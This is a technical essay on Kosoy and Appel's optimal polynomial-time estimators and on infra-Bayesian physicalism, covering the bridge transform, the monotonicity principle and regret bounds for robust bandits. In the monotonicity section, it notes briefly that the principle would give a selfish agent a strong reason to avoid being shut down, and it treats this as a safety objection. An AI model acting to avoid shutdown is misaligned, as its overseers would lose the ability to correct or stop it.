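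Their hard question consists of $h(x)$ and a second string $y$, which selects some of the bits of $x$. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are ones. For example, if $x$ is 1011 and $y$ is 0110, then $y$ selects the second and third bits of $x$, which are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. The answer is easy to compute from $x$ and $y$, but the question gives $h(x)$ instead of $x$. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that an efficient algorithm that predicted the answer noticeably better than a coin flip could be used to recover $x$. The constant estimate 1/2 is therefore optimal.

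Now suppose that half the inputs are hard questions of this kind, and that the other half have the answer written at the end. A marker at the start tells the two kinds apart. These are the errors of four estimators:

| Estimate on easy inputs | Estimate on hard inputs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The written answer | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The written answer | 0.6 | 0.130 |
| The written answer | A guess of 0 or 1 | 0.250 |
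| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |

The estimator in the top row is optimal. If a rival could predict 51 percent of the hard answers correctly, it would output 0.51 or 0.49 and get an error of 0.12495. Even this improvement of 0.00005 would show that the top estimator was not optimal, because it would not shrink as the inputs got longer.

### Errors that no efficient algorithm can predict

Optimality has a nearly equivalent form that is often easier to use. It is that for every efficient algorithm $S$ with bounded output,

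$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_n}\bigl[(P(n,x)-f(x))\cdot S(n,x,P(n,x))\bigr]\approx 0$$

In other words, no efficient algorithm can tell where the estimator is too high or too low, even if it sees the estimate.

To see why an optimal estimator has this property, suppose that the average above is $c$, and that $S$ stays between −1 and 1. A rival can correct the estimator by replying $P-cS$. Multiplying out the square shows that the rival's error is lower by at least

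$$2c\cdot c-c^2=c^2$$

Since $P$ is optimal, $c^2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so $c$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For example, if an estimator outputs 0.7 on all the hard inputs above, and $S$ is 1 on those inputs and 0 on the easy ones, then $c$ is 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from the estimator's output on the hard inputs lowers the error from 0.145 to 0.130.

The rival needs a rough value for the size of its correction, which may vary with the problem size. The proof therefore gives it a few extra bits for each problem size, called "advice" in complexity theory. Advice can depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself, and the time needed to produce it doesn't count toward the running time.

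The converse needs no advice. For any rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(Q-P)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(P-f)(Q-P)]$$

The last term is close to zero because $Q-P$ is efficient to compute. So $Q$ does worse than $P$ by about the average squared difference between them. If $Q$ also has uncorrelated errors, the two estimators must therefore nearly agree on average. This makes the estimated probability almost unique, at least for typical inputs.

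The condition closely resembles the one that defines a logical inductor. If $P$ is the price of a share that pays $f$, then $(f-P)\cdot S$ is the profit on $S$ shares. Kosoy and Appel describe $S$ as an adversary who cannot exploit the estimator. But their adversary may switch abruptly from buying to selling at a price of 50 cents, which a trader in a logical induction market may not do. Abrupt switches are harmless here because the answers are fixed before anyone chooses an estimator, so no question can be about the estimate it will receive.

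Kosoy and Appel mention results they left out of the paper on systems of estimators for quantities that depend on the estimators themselves. The proofs use a theorem related to the fixed-point theorem behind reflective oracles, and they require random advice.

### Calibration

If an estimator gives a probability between 70 and 80 percent for many inputs, the answer should be yes for between 70 and 80 percent of them. To derive this, let $S$ be 1 when the estimate is in that range and 0 otherwise. The condition then means that the estimates in that range are not too high or too low on average.

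The argument is weak for ranges that the estimator seldom uses. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs get estimates in the range, an average error of $c$ over all inputs allows a bias of up to $c/\alpha$ within the range. With $c=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bias can be as large as 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Appel prove a better bound of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ for estimators that remain optimal when their rivals have enough advice. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bias is at most 0.1 when $\alpha=0.01$ and at most 0.02 when $\alpha=0.25$.

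The better bound comes from the fact that an estimator that is optimal for one distribution stays optimal when some inputs become more common, as long as an efficient algorithm can compute how much more common each one becomes. In the example with easy and hard inputs, 1/2 would still be the best estimate if the new distribution contained only the hard inputs. The permitted error grows if the new distribution concentrates on inputs that used to be rare.

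### Sums, conditions and products

Optimal estimates obey approximate versions of the usual laws of probability. If two questions can't both have the answer yes, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate of whether either answer is yes. This follows in one line from the condition on uncorrelated errors.

One can define the conditional probability of $A$ given $B$ by dividing the estimate for "both $A$ and $B$" by the estimate for $B$, or by finding the best estimator of $A$ on only the inputs where $B$ is true. Kosoy and Appel prove that both methods give optimal estimators. The permitted error grows in inverse proportion to the probability of $B$, so it is 1,000 times larger when $B$ holds on one input in 1,000 than when $B$ always holds. Logical inductors' conditional estimates are also less reliable when the condition is improbable.

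A new result is that two optimal conditional estimators nearly agree even on inputs where the condition is false, provided that the condition never looks much less likely than it is on average. Suppose each question contains a visible bit and hides another bit behind a one-way function, as above, and the answer is yes if the two are equal. Given that the hidden bit is 1, the answer can be read from the visible bit. This is the right conditional estimate even for inputs where the hidden bit is 0. An estimator that did something else on just those inputs would have to recognize them, and no efficient algorithm can.

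Kosoy and Appel connect this with paradoxes in decision theory, where an agent must consider what would follow from an action it will not take. The theorem gives a good answer when the agent cannot predict its own choice. But the guarantee no longer holds once the agent has learned that it always takes the five-dollar bill, which is the case that caused trouble for agents based on logical inductors.

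The product rule was the hardest to establish. Two answers may be independent for a limited reasoner, even though both are fixed facts, because learning one gives it no usable help in finding the other. Kosoy and Appel do not define this kind of independence in general, but they prove the product rule for an important case. In this case, the first answer depends only on part of the input. Given that part, an efficient algorithm can generate random inputs that contain it, along with unbiased estimates of the second answer for those inputs. The reasoner could then have produced equivalent information without help, so the product of the two estimates is optimal. For example, the probability that two separate hidden bits are both 1 is a quarter. ARC's heuristic estimators presume independence when there is no reason to think otherwise, whereas here independence follows from a condition that can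 be checked.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy and Appel prove two general existence theorems. In both, the estimator has a time allowance $k$ separate from the problem size $n$, so its estimate can improve when it has more time to compute.

One theorem gives an estimator for every problem, including those that no program can solve, but the estimator needs advice. For each $n$ and $k$, the advice string is the best program that runs in $k$ steps and is below a certain length, which can be as small as the logarithm of $k$. The estimator reads this program and runs it. Kosoy and Appel call such estimators semi-realistic because finding the program in advance may take an enormous amount of computation or be impossible.

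The other theorem needs no advice if an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. Kosoy and Appel compare this to an exam whose author knows the solutions without being any cleverer than the students. The hidden-bit problem is an example, since the author picks $x$ and $y$ first, works out the answer, and prints only $h(x)$ and $y$. The estimator then proceeds as follows:

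1. It generates a number of sample questions and answers proportional to $(\log k)^2$.
2. It runs every program up to about $\log_2 k$ bits long on all the samples, for $k$ steps each.
3. It picks the program with the lowest average squared error and runs it on the real question.

When $k$ is one million and answers are between 0 and 1, the estimator tests about a million programs of up to 19 bits on 722 samples, which takes up to about 760 trillion steps. It tests a 100-bit program only when $k$ reaches about $10^{30}$.

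The method is standard in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of generalizing from examples. It assumes only that one of the programs does best, not that any of them is right, whereas Solomonoff's guarantee assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses.

Unlike AIXI, LIA and BRIAs, the estimator also belongs to the class of programs it tests. Testing programs that take $k$ steps takes it roughly $k^2$ steps, which is still polynomial when $k$ is. A hypothesis could defeat an equally fast BRIA by predicting its choice, but the questions here don't depend on the estimator, so no program can defeat the estimator this way.

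The price is a weaker standard of error. Instead of being negligible, the excess error $\varepsilon(n,k)$ over a rival must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty}\frac{\varepsilon(n,k)}{k\log k}\ \le\ C\log\log p(n)$$

for some constant $C$ and polynomial $p$. Without $\varepsilon$, the sum on the left would be infinite, so the excess can't stay above any fixed level forever as the time allowance grows. But $1/(k\log k)$ adds up extremely slowly. If the right-hand side were 1, with natural logarithms, an excess error of 0.1 could last from $k=10$ to about $k=10^{22{,}026}$. The theorem gives the total a limit, which is more than a logical inductor offers, but the limit is far too loose to show that a real computer would do well.

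### Problems without one

Some problems have no optimal estimator that works without advice. The proof uses a question whose answer depends only on the problem size, so all inputs of size 50 have the same answer, as do all inputs of size 51. A rival estimator with one bit of advice per size could store each answer and never be wrong.

An optimal estimator without advice must do almost as well as the rival that uses one bit of advice. Fixing that bit to 0 or 1 turns the rival into one of two ordinary algorithms without advice. At every size, the optimal estimator does at least about as well as both, and one of them is right, so the estimator must be almost perfect. If the answers are too hard for any efficient algorithm to find, no such estimator exists.

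Such questions occur within NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where an efficient algorithm can check a proof of "yes". Kosoy and Appel conclude that an optimal estimator without advice is unlikely to exist for NP problems in general. They prove in their first existence theorem that advice of logarithmic length is enough, but leave open whether a fixed number of advice bits would be.

### One problem that stands for many

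Computer scientists often show that one problem is at least as hard as a whole class by translating every problem in the class into it. The translations normally used in average-case complexity don't preserve optimal estimators. Consider an easy version of the earlier problem, where both $x$ and $y$ are given and the task is to find the same parity. Replacing $x$ with $h(x)$ translates it into the hard version with the same answer. The best estimate for the hard version is 1/2, with an error of 0.25, but the easy version can be solved with zero error.

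Kosoy and Appel therefore require that an efficient algorithm can approximately undo the translation, by taking a translated question and generating random originals that lead to it. Among NP problems whose inputs an efficient algorithm can generate, they construct one into which all the others translate. Each of its questions contains a random program that checks proofs, a time limit, a random program that generates inputs, and one of the inputs it generated. An optimal estimator for this problem would yield one for every problem in the class.

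The permitted error can include a very large constant factor. Suppose the checking program and the generating program for a particular problem are each 100 bits long. They appear together in only one in $2^{200}$ of the random questions, so the permitted error for that problem may be about $10^{60}$ times as large as for the universal one. This factor doesn't affect the theorem because it does not grow with the problem size, but it leaves no guarantee at any size that matters in practice.

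### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

The definition, the laws of probability, the existence theorems and the completeness result need no unproved assumptions. Kosoy and Appel use such assumptions for three examples and conclusions:

- The estimate of 1/2 for hidden bits is optimal if one-to-one one-way functions exist.
- The estimate stays optimal against rivals with long advice strings if some such function is also hard to invert for algorithms with advice.
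- NP problems in general have no optimal estimator without advice if some NP problem whose answers depend only on the input's size is too hard for randomized algorithms in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial means a running time such as $2^{(\log n)^2}$, slightly longer than any polynomial.

All of these would imply that P and NP are different, so none has a proof. In October 2026, however, AI systems refuted a famous stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables can be made true. It held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

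$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

Neither affects Kosoy and Appel's assumptions, because the new algorithms are still far slower than quasi-polynomial. If the unstated constant in OpenAI's bound is 1, the bound for 65,536 variables is $2^{65{,}536}$ steps, no better than trying every combination, while a quasi-polynomial algorithm that took $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ steps would need $2^{256}$. The exponent in OpenAI's bound drops to half the number of variables only when there are $2^{256}$ variables. As Computational Complexity notes, the refutation also yields a slightly faster way to decide any problem whose proofs take $T$ steps to check, but the time remains close to $2^T$. The assumption about one-way functions is only that some suitable function exists,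 so it does not depend on the security of any particular cipher.

### Averages over questions and lists of sentences

An example with the digits of π shows how these guarantees differ from those of logical induction. Suppose the question is whether digit number $x$ is a 7, where $x$ is a random $n$-bit number. Known methods for computing the digit take a number of steps exponential in $n$. If no efficient algorithm can predict these digits better than chance, the constant 0.1 is an optimal estimate, with an average squared error of 0.09.

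The estimator stays optimal even if we make it certain that digit number $2^{n-1}$ is a 7, for every $n$. This affects only one of the $2^{n-1}$ inputs of size $n$, so the average error hardly changes, even though the estimator will be overconfident about these digits forever. A logical inductor can't stay overconfident about them. A program can easily write down the list of these claims, so the inductor's prices for them must approach 10 cents.

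A logical inductor has the opposite gap. The theorems about efficient lists give no guarantee for a question picked at random from all $n$-bit questions, because a list contains only one sentence per day, while the number of $n$-bit questions doubles with each extra bit. An optimal estimator handles almost any such question and answers in polynomial time, whereas a logical inductor's prices must take longer than polynomial time to compute.

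When many similar questions come from a known source, such as an exam or a stream of coded messages, an optimal polynomial-time estimator seems to give a more useful guarantee than a logical inductor. But the estimator doesn't identify the distribution the questions come from, and the right estimate depends on it. Suppose someone picks a prime half the time and a product of two large primes the other half. A reasoner without enough time to tell them apart should assign probability 1/2 to the number being prime, but a number of the same size on a license plate might deserve a much lower estimate. Someone who meets a single question often doesn't know which distribution produced it. A logical inductor doesn't need a distribution, and it can also assign probabilities to sentences that are never proved or disproved.

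Like the logical induction criterion, the definition of an optimal estimator guarantees nothing at any particular size. As Kosoy and Appel acknowledge, an algorithm can always store a finite number of answers, so the definition has to ignore finitely many sizes. An estimator that returns 0 for every question up to size one million can still be optimal.

### The plan for a naturalized AIXI

Kosoy meant the estimators, which she first called optimal predictors, to be part of a theory of embedded agents. For her, solving naturalized AIXI meant completing a measure of intelligence she had proposed earlier. The measure scores how well a program pursues a given goal when the program is one of the computations in the world. Like updateless decision theory, it evaluates whole policies.

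Calculating this score requires knowing how fully the goal is achieved if the program behaves in a certain way. That depends on the results of long computations, which AIXI's formula would take as given. Kosoy wanted to use an optimal estimator's expected value instead. Kosoy and Appel make the general argument that an ideal agent maximizes expected utility, but the exact expectation is usually too hard to compute, so the natural substitute for a limited agent is the best estimate it has time to compute.

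She hoped to use the measure to work out what people value, by finding the goal for which a person's behaviour scores highest. She expected a rigorous definition of the measure soon, but several parts were missing. She thought the treatment of actions the program doesn't take needed substantial changes. Her theorem about false conditions helps with these actions only if they are hard to predict. She also had not settled how to represent the agent's own starting beliefs.

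The limits of an asymptotic definition also matter more for an agent than for a list of questions. Kosoy observed at the time that by choosing an agent's starting beliefs about mathematics, one can make it behave in any way when it has little time to think. Its estimates would improve with more thought, but most decisions have a deadline. An estimator also takes the distribution of questions as given, while an agent's actions change which questions it will face.

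From 2018 on, Kosoy pursued what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. This partly continued her earlier work, since her existence theorem without advice was already about learning from examples. But that theorem lacked a connection to reward, which Kosoy also finds missing in logical induction. An estimator minimizes its squared error on all questions alike, including those that affect no decision.

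The new approach had its own difficulties. An agent that learns by acting can fall into traps, as in Hutter's example of heaven and hell, which makes it unclear what it would mean for the agent to be able to learn. The world may also be too complicated to appear among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy's later theory of embedded agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, starts from hypotheses that describe the world only in part, and it lets an agent hold beliefs directly about computations.

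## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: which computations does the world run?

An embedded agent cannot store a complete description of its world, so any hypothesis it treats as complete is false, and the usual Bayesian guarantees no longer apply. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who also writes as Diffractor), therefore uses partial descriptions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is their attempt to build a theory of embedded agents on this basis.

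### Hypotheses that leave things open

False hypotheses can do harm even in the parts of the world that are easy to predict. Kosoy illustrated this to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, with a sequence of bits in which only the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent has considered. Suppose that each even bit is a 1 with probability 0.8, that the odd bits are all 1, and that the agent has two hypotheses:

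- The first is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin flips.
- The second treats the even bits as fair coin flips and gives each odd bit a 90 percent chance of being a 1.

Both are wrong about the odd bits, but the second is less wrong, so its weight relative to the first typically grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every pair of bits. After 20 pairs, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in its favour. The agent then treats the even bits as coin flips, although it started with a correct description of them.

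An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the even bits and leave the odd bits open. Formally, it is the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all probability distributions that fit the description, so nothing the odd bits do can count against it. The agent rates each action $a$ by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and picks the action with the highest rating:

$$\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[U(a)]$$

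Suppose the set contains two weather forecasts, one with a 20 percent chance of rain and one with a 70 percent chance. Going out without an umbrella has a utility of 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 0.5 either way.

| | 20% chance of rain | 70% chance of rain | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Umbrella | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

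The infra-Bayesian agent takes the umbrella, whereas an agent that averaged the two forecasts would leave it at home. The set also has to contain every mixture of the two forecasts, but this doesn't change the worst case. As long as the chance of rain stays between 20 and 70 percent, the agent can count on an expected utility of 0.5 a day with an umbrella but only 0.3 without one, even if the chance changes from day to day.

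In 1989, before infra-Bayesianism existed, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the decision rule from axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Appel combined it with a theory of learning and a way of updating on evidence that keeps plans consistent. An agent that plans today to do something tomorrow if the sun shines will still want to do it when the sun does shine.

The theory still assumes that the truth fits one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is easier to satisfy than the grain of truth condition, because a hypothesis can leave open whatever the agent cannot describe. But a hypothesis that leaves more open guarantees less. For example, if it allowed any probability of rain from 0 to 1, the worst case without an umbrella would be 0.

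### Why observations are the wrong starting point

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) object to framing hypotheses in terms of an agent's observations. Physics describes particles and fields, not the pixels of a particular camera, so AIXI's hypotheses need extra rules to translate between the two. Kosoy and Appel call these bridge rules and expect them to be longer than the laws of physics.

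This gives the agent strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event in AIXI's terms, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight, and no earlier observation counts against it. A physicist would consider a law of nature that depended on one camera far more contrived than a 20-bit difference implies.

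AIXI also assumes that it exists, so it cannot use the theory of evolution, for example, to explain why it exists.

### Beliefs about physics and computations together

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from no particular point of view. It uses a set Φ of possible physical histories, which can differ from one hypothesis to another, and a set Γ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. For example, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. The hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical history.

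Logical uncertainty is therefore part of every hypothesis. An agent that doesn't know what a program will output treats several computational universes as possible. If a computer runs the program and displays the result, the hypothesis allows only pairs in which the number on the screen matches the program's output, so the agent can learn the output by looking. Even programs that never halt get an output in each computational universe, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

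Like the theory of optimal estimators, infra-Bayesian physicalism uses no axioms or proofs. But it has no counterpart to the theorem that a logical inductor's prices for claims that a remote digit of π has a particular value converge to 1/10. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism uses the treatment of logical uncertainty without adding to it.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to derive which programs the world runs, because a physicalist hypothesis doesn't list them. The idea is that a world runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different.

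The transform adds a third item to each pair of a computational universe $y$ and a physical history $x$. This is a set $\alpha$ of computational universes, which includes $y$ and represents what the physical history leaves undecided about computations. If all members of $\alpha$ agree on a program's output, the world runs that program. For a simple hypothesis that only lists which pairs are possible, the transform allows a set $\alpha$ if

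$$(y',x)\ \text{is possible for every } y'\in\alpha$$

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen either shows the output or stays blank. If the screen shows a 1, the only possible computational universe is the one where the output is 1. So $\alpha$ is {1}, and the program is running. If the screen is blank, both outputs are possible. Then $\alpha$ can be {0, 1}, which means the program isn't running. But $\alpha$ can also contain only the actual output, which means the program is running somewhere that the hypothesis doesn't describe.

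The full definition applies the same test to probabilities. The test starts with a distribution over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ and a rule that replaces each computational universe with some other one. It applies the rule to the distribution, discards the triples whose new universe lies outside $\alpha$, and then ignores $\alpha$. The result must belong to the original hypothesis for every such rule. Discarding triples loses probability, so Kosoy and Appel's sets also include distributions whose total probability is less than one.

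For example, suppose that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1, and that the hypothesis leaves the output open. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is at most this overlap,

$$1-d_{TV}=0.3+0.1=0.4$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the distributions are. The lamp behaves as if it were connected to the program 60 percent of the time, on for a 0 and off for a 1. The other 40 percent of the time, it is on with probability 0.75 whatever the program outputs.

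The theory needs sets of distributions because the test compares what the world would look like under different outputs, so the hypothesis has to leave the output open. Kosoy explains that if a hypothesis is a single distribution, more or less every program counts as always running under the bridge transform.

"Running" a computation has a very broad meaning here. Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that a world runs 7 × 9 if anyone ever works it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

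Whether a program is running can also seem to depend on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis rules out the output 0 in advance, $\alpha$ is {1} even when the screen is blank, so the program counts as running. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that an agent that has learned the output is itself part of the physical world, so the world does contain a record of the output.

### How the agent finds itself

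The agent's own program, $G$, takes a history of actions and observations as input and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent checks whether the world runs $G$ on the input "red room". It compares how the world would look if $G$ returned "raise the left hand" on that input with how it would look if $G$ returned "raise the right hand". If the two differ, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs its own source code to make this comparison, and its program can contain that code.

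This theory gives no special status to cameras or robot arms, and it treats the robot's computer as part of the physical history like everything else. After an anvil crushes the computer, nothing in the world depends on what $G$ would have done next, so the world no longer runs $G$ on later inputs. The theory can therefore represent the agent's destruction as an ordinary physical event. Hypotheses in which the agent never exists hardly affect its decisions, because its choices make no difference there, and so those that explain its existence gain influence.

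The number of copies of the agent makes no difference, because the world either runs $G$ on a given input or it doesn't. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that copies can be hard to count. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many there are if the servers stand side by side, or if a single machine performs every step twice to catch errors.

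For each policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which $G$'s outputs match that policy, and calculates the worst expected loss among them. (Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities.) It then picks the policy whose worst expected loss is lowest. The hypotheses must leave the agent's own actions open. If a hypothesis predicted that the agent would take the five-dollar bill, no possibility would remain in which it took the ten. The expected loss of taking the ten would then be zero, the best possible score when losses cannot be negative.

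Kosoy and Appel only require the outputs to match the policy on histories that the agent has really lived through, meaning that the world also runs $G$ on every earlier part of the history. Without this restriction, the agent would also be choosing for any simulation of itself with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn anything. The restriction seems necessary, but it excludes a problem that embedded agents have, because damage can change what a robot remembers. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative.

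They also check the theory against the ordinary case. If an agent has a fixed boundary and its computer cannot simulate the agent, the physicalist calculation gives each policy the same loss as the usual calculation.

### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's goals concern computations instead of observations or physical objects. It can care about a person it will never meet, because that person's mind is a computation that the world may or may not run. If it wants paperclips, it wants the world to run computations that simulate a world with many paperclips, and it doesn't distinguish real paperclips from simulated ones.

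In the 2021 theory, these goals have to obey the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green room. Its losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ \ge\ L(\text{red only})\ \ge\ L(\text{both})$$

and the same with green in place of red. It may prefer red to green or green to red, but having neither experience must be at least as bad as any other outcome.

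This follows from the example of the blank screen. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but can't rule it out. Suppose a program simulates someone in pain, and the agent assigns a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The program might always be running somewhere unseen, so the worst-case loss is 1 for every policy, and the preference doesn't affect the agent's choice. By contrast, an agent that wants the program to run can lower its worst-case loss by running it.

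Kosoy and Appel justify this asymmetry by pointing out that a finer description of the world can reveal computations that a coarser one leaves out. For example, one hypothesis might describe the world in terms of tennis balls, and a finer one might describe the same world in terms of atoms. There might always be a finer description still, so if we ruled out a computation too early, we would have to retract that conclusion after learning more.

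The principle has consequences that few people would accept. It implies that for a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad, and that for an unselfish agent, any world is at least as good as no world at all. But people can easily imagine lives and worlds they would consider worse than nothing. The principle is also a problem for safety, because a selfish agent would have a strong reason to avoid being shut down.

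Kosoy and Appel offer four replies, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. Their preferences may need a different theory.
- The formalism is wrong and needs a change, although the obvious change would damage its other properties.
- No agent can be certain what follows its own death. A preference for death over suffering might really be a belief that something better than the worst case could follow.
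- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The third reply seems strained, because someone can want a simulation of pain to stop without expecting anything to follow it. The first is more plausible, but it means the theory doesn't describe the agents whose values an AI is supposed to learn. Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical harm might be small, because an AI that followed a monotonic version of a person's values would mainly go wrong when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse. About a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

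Ogren presents a way to remove the principle, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. If the screen is blank and the hypothesis leaves the output open, the transform treats the program as not running. An agent can then prefer that a program not run, and act on that preference.

Under the old transform, making a hypothesis more specific never introduces new possibilities about what is running. The new, conservative transform lacks this property. Suppose again that the screen is blank, and the agent replaces its open hypothesis with one on which the output is 1. The conservative transform then switches from "not running" to "running", which it had excluded under the open hypothesis. This is a drawback, but it seems much less serious than forbidding the agent to want less suffering.

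### What physicalist agents can learn, and at what cost

Kosoy and Appel proved many properties of the bridge transform but no regret bounds. Kosoy described to Filan what a first result might look like. If the agent can find out which hypothesis is true by doing an experiment or running a program, without incurring any loss, then its loss should be as low as if it had known the answer from the start. These are easy cases that exclude the traps that make learning by acting dangerous. In 2025, Ogren still called the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap.

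The theory does include a measure of intelligence of the kind that Kosoy had once hoped to base on optimal estimators. It compares the agent's program with policies drawn at random:

$$g=-\log_2\Pr\bigl(\text{a random policy's loss is no higher than the program's}\bigr)$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, the program scores 10. A physicalist AIXI with a perfect score does not exist, because the theory applies only to agents with source code, which AIXI lacks. Kosoy and Appel expect that programs can reach any finite score through brute-force search over policies.

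The amount of computation required depends on the hypotheses, and there is no general theory of it. Kosoy and Appel did not define the physicalist counterpart of Solomonoff's weights in detail, but with those weights the best policy would presumably be uncomputable, as AIXI is. Calculating the bridge transform directly also takes a lot of computation. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 computational universes, which can form about $10^{308}$ different sets $\alpha$.

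Researchers have made more progress on infra-Bayesian agents with an ordinary boundary between input and output. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks an option $x$ and sees an outcome. The true hypothesis only limits what the outcome's distribution can be, and an adversary picks the distribution within those limits. Let $V^*$ be the best worst-case reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could secure in each round. The regret over $T$ rounds is

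$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. In the umbrella example, $V^*$ is 0.5, so the learner has to earn nearly 0.5 a day on average without being told the range of forecasts.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of such problems, but left open whether an efficient program could achieve this. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning with a limited number of states, again without an efficient method. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements infra-Bayesian agents in a finite setting and reports that they are more robust than classical agents in the worst case. This advantage is expected, since the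 agents are designed for the worst case, and results in a finite setting show little about larger problems.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave an efficient learner with a proven regret bound for a class of these problems with infinitely many options. The options are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, where both balls can have any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both points. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the chosen option to the average outcome. The adversary controls any parts of the outcome that the equations leave undetermined. They note that if the number of options is finite, an older algorithm called Exp3 already runs in polynomial time and keeps regret growing like $\sqrt{T}$.

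A simpler version of the learner works in blocks of rounds:

1. It keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of options and average outcomes it considers possible.
2. It picks the option with the best worst-case reward within this region. If the region contains no outcome at all for some option, it tries that option first.
3. It repeats the option for a whole block and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

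Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the block length. In all other full blocks, the learner earns about as much as it expected or more. It never has to learn about outcomes the adversary doesn't use.

This version's regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. A second version ends a block as soon as the evidence against its expectations is strong enough, which reduces the growth to $\sqrt{T}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes. Over a million rounds, it reduces total regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from such factors.

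Kosoy and Pathak also show that this success is narrow. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes come from a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the options form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. NP-hard means no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. In these cases, calculating the best option is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. They also construct a problem where that calculation is easy but learning is still computationally hard.
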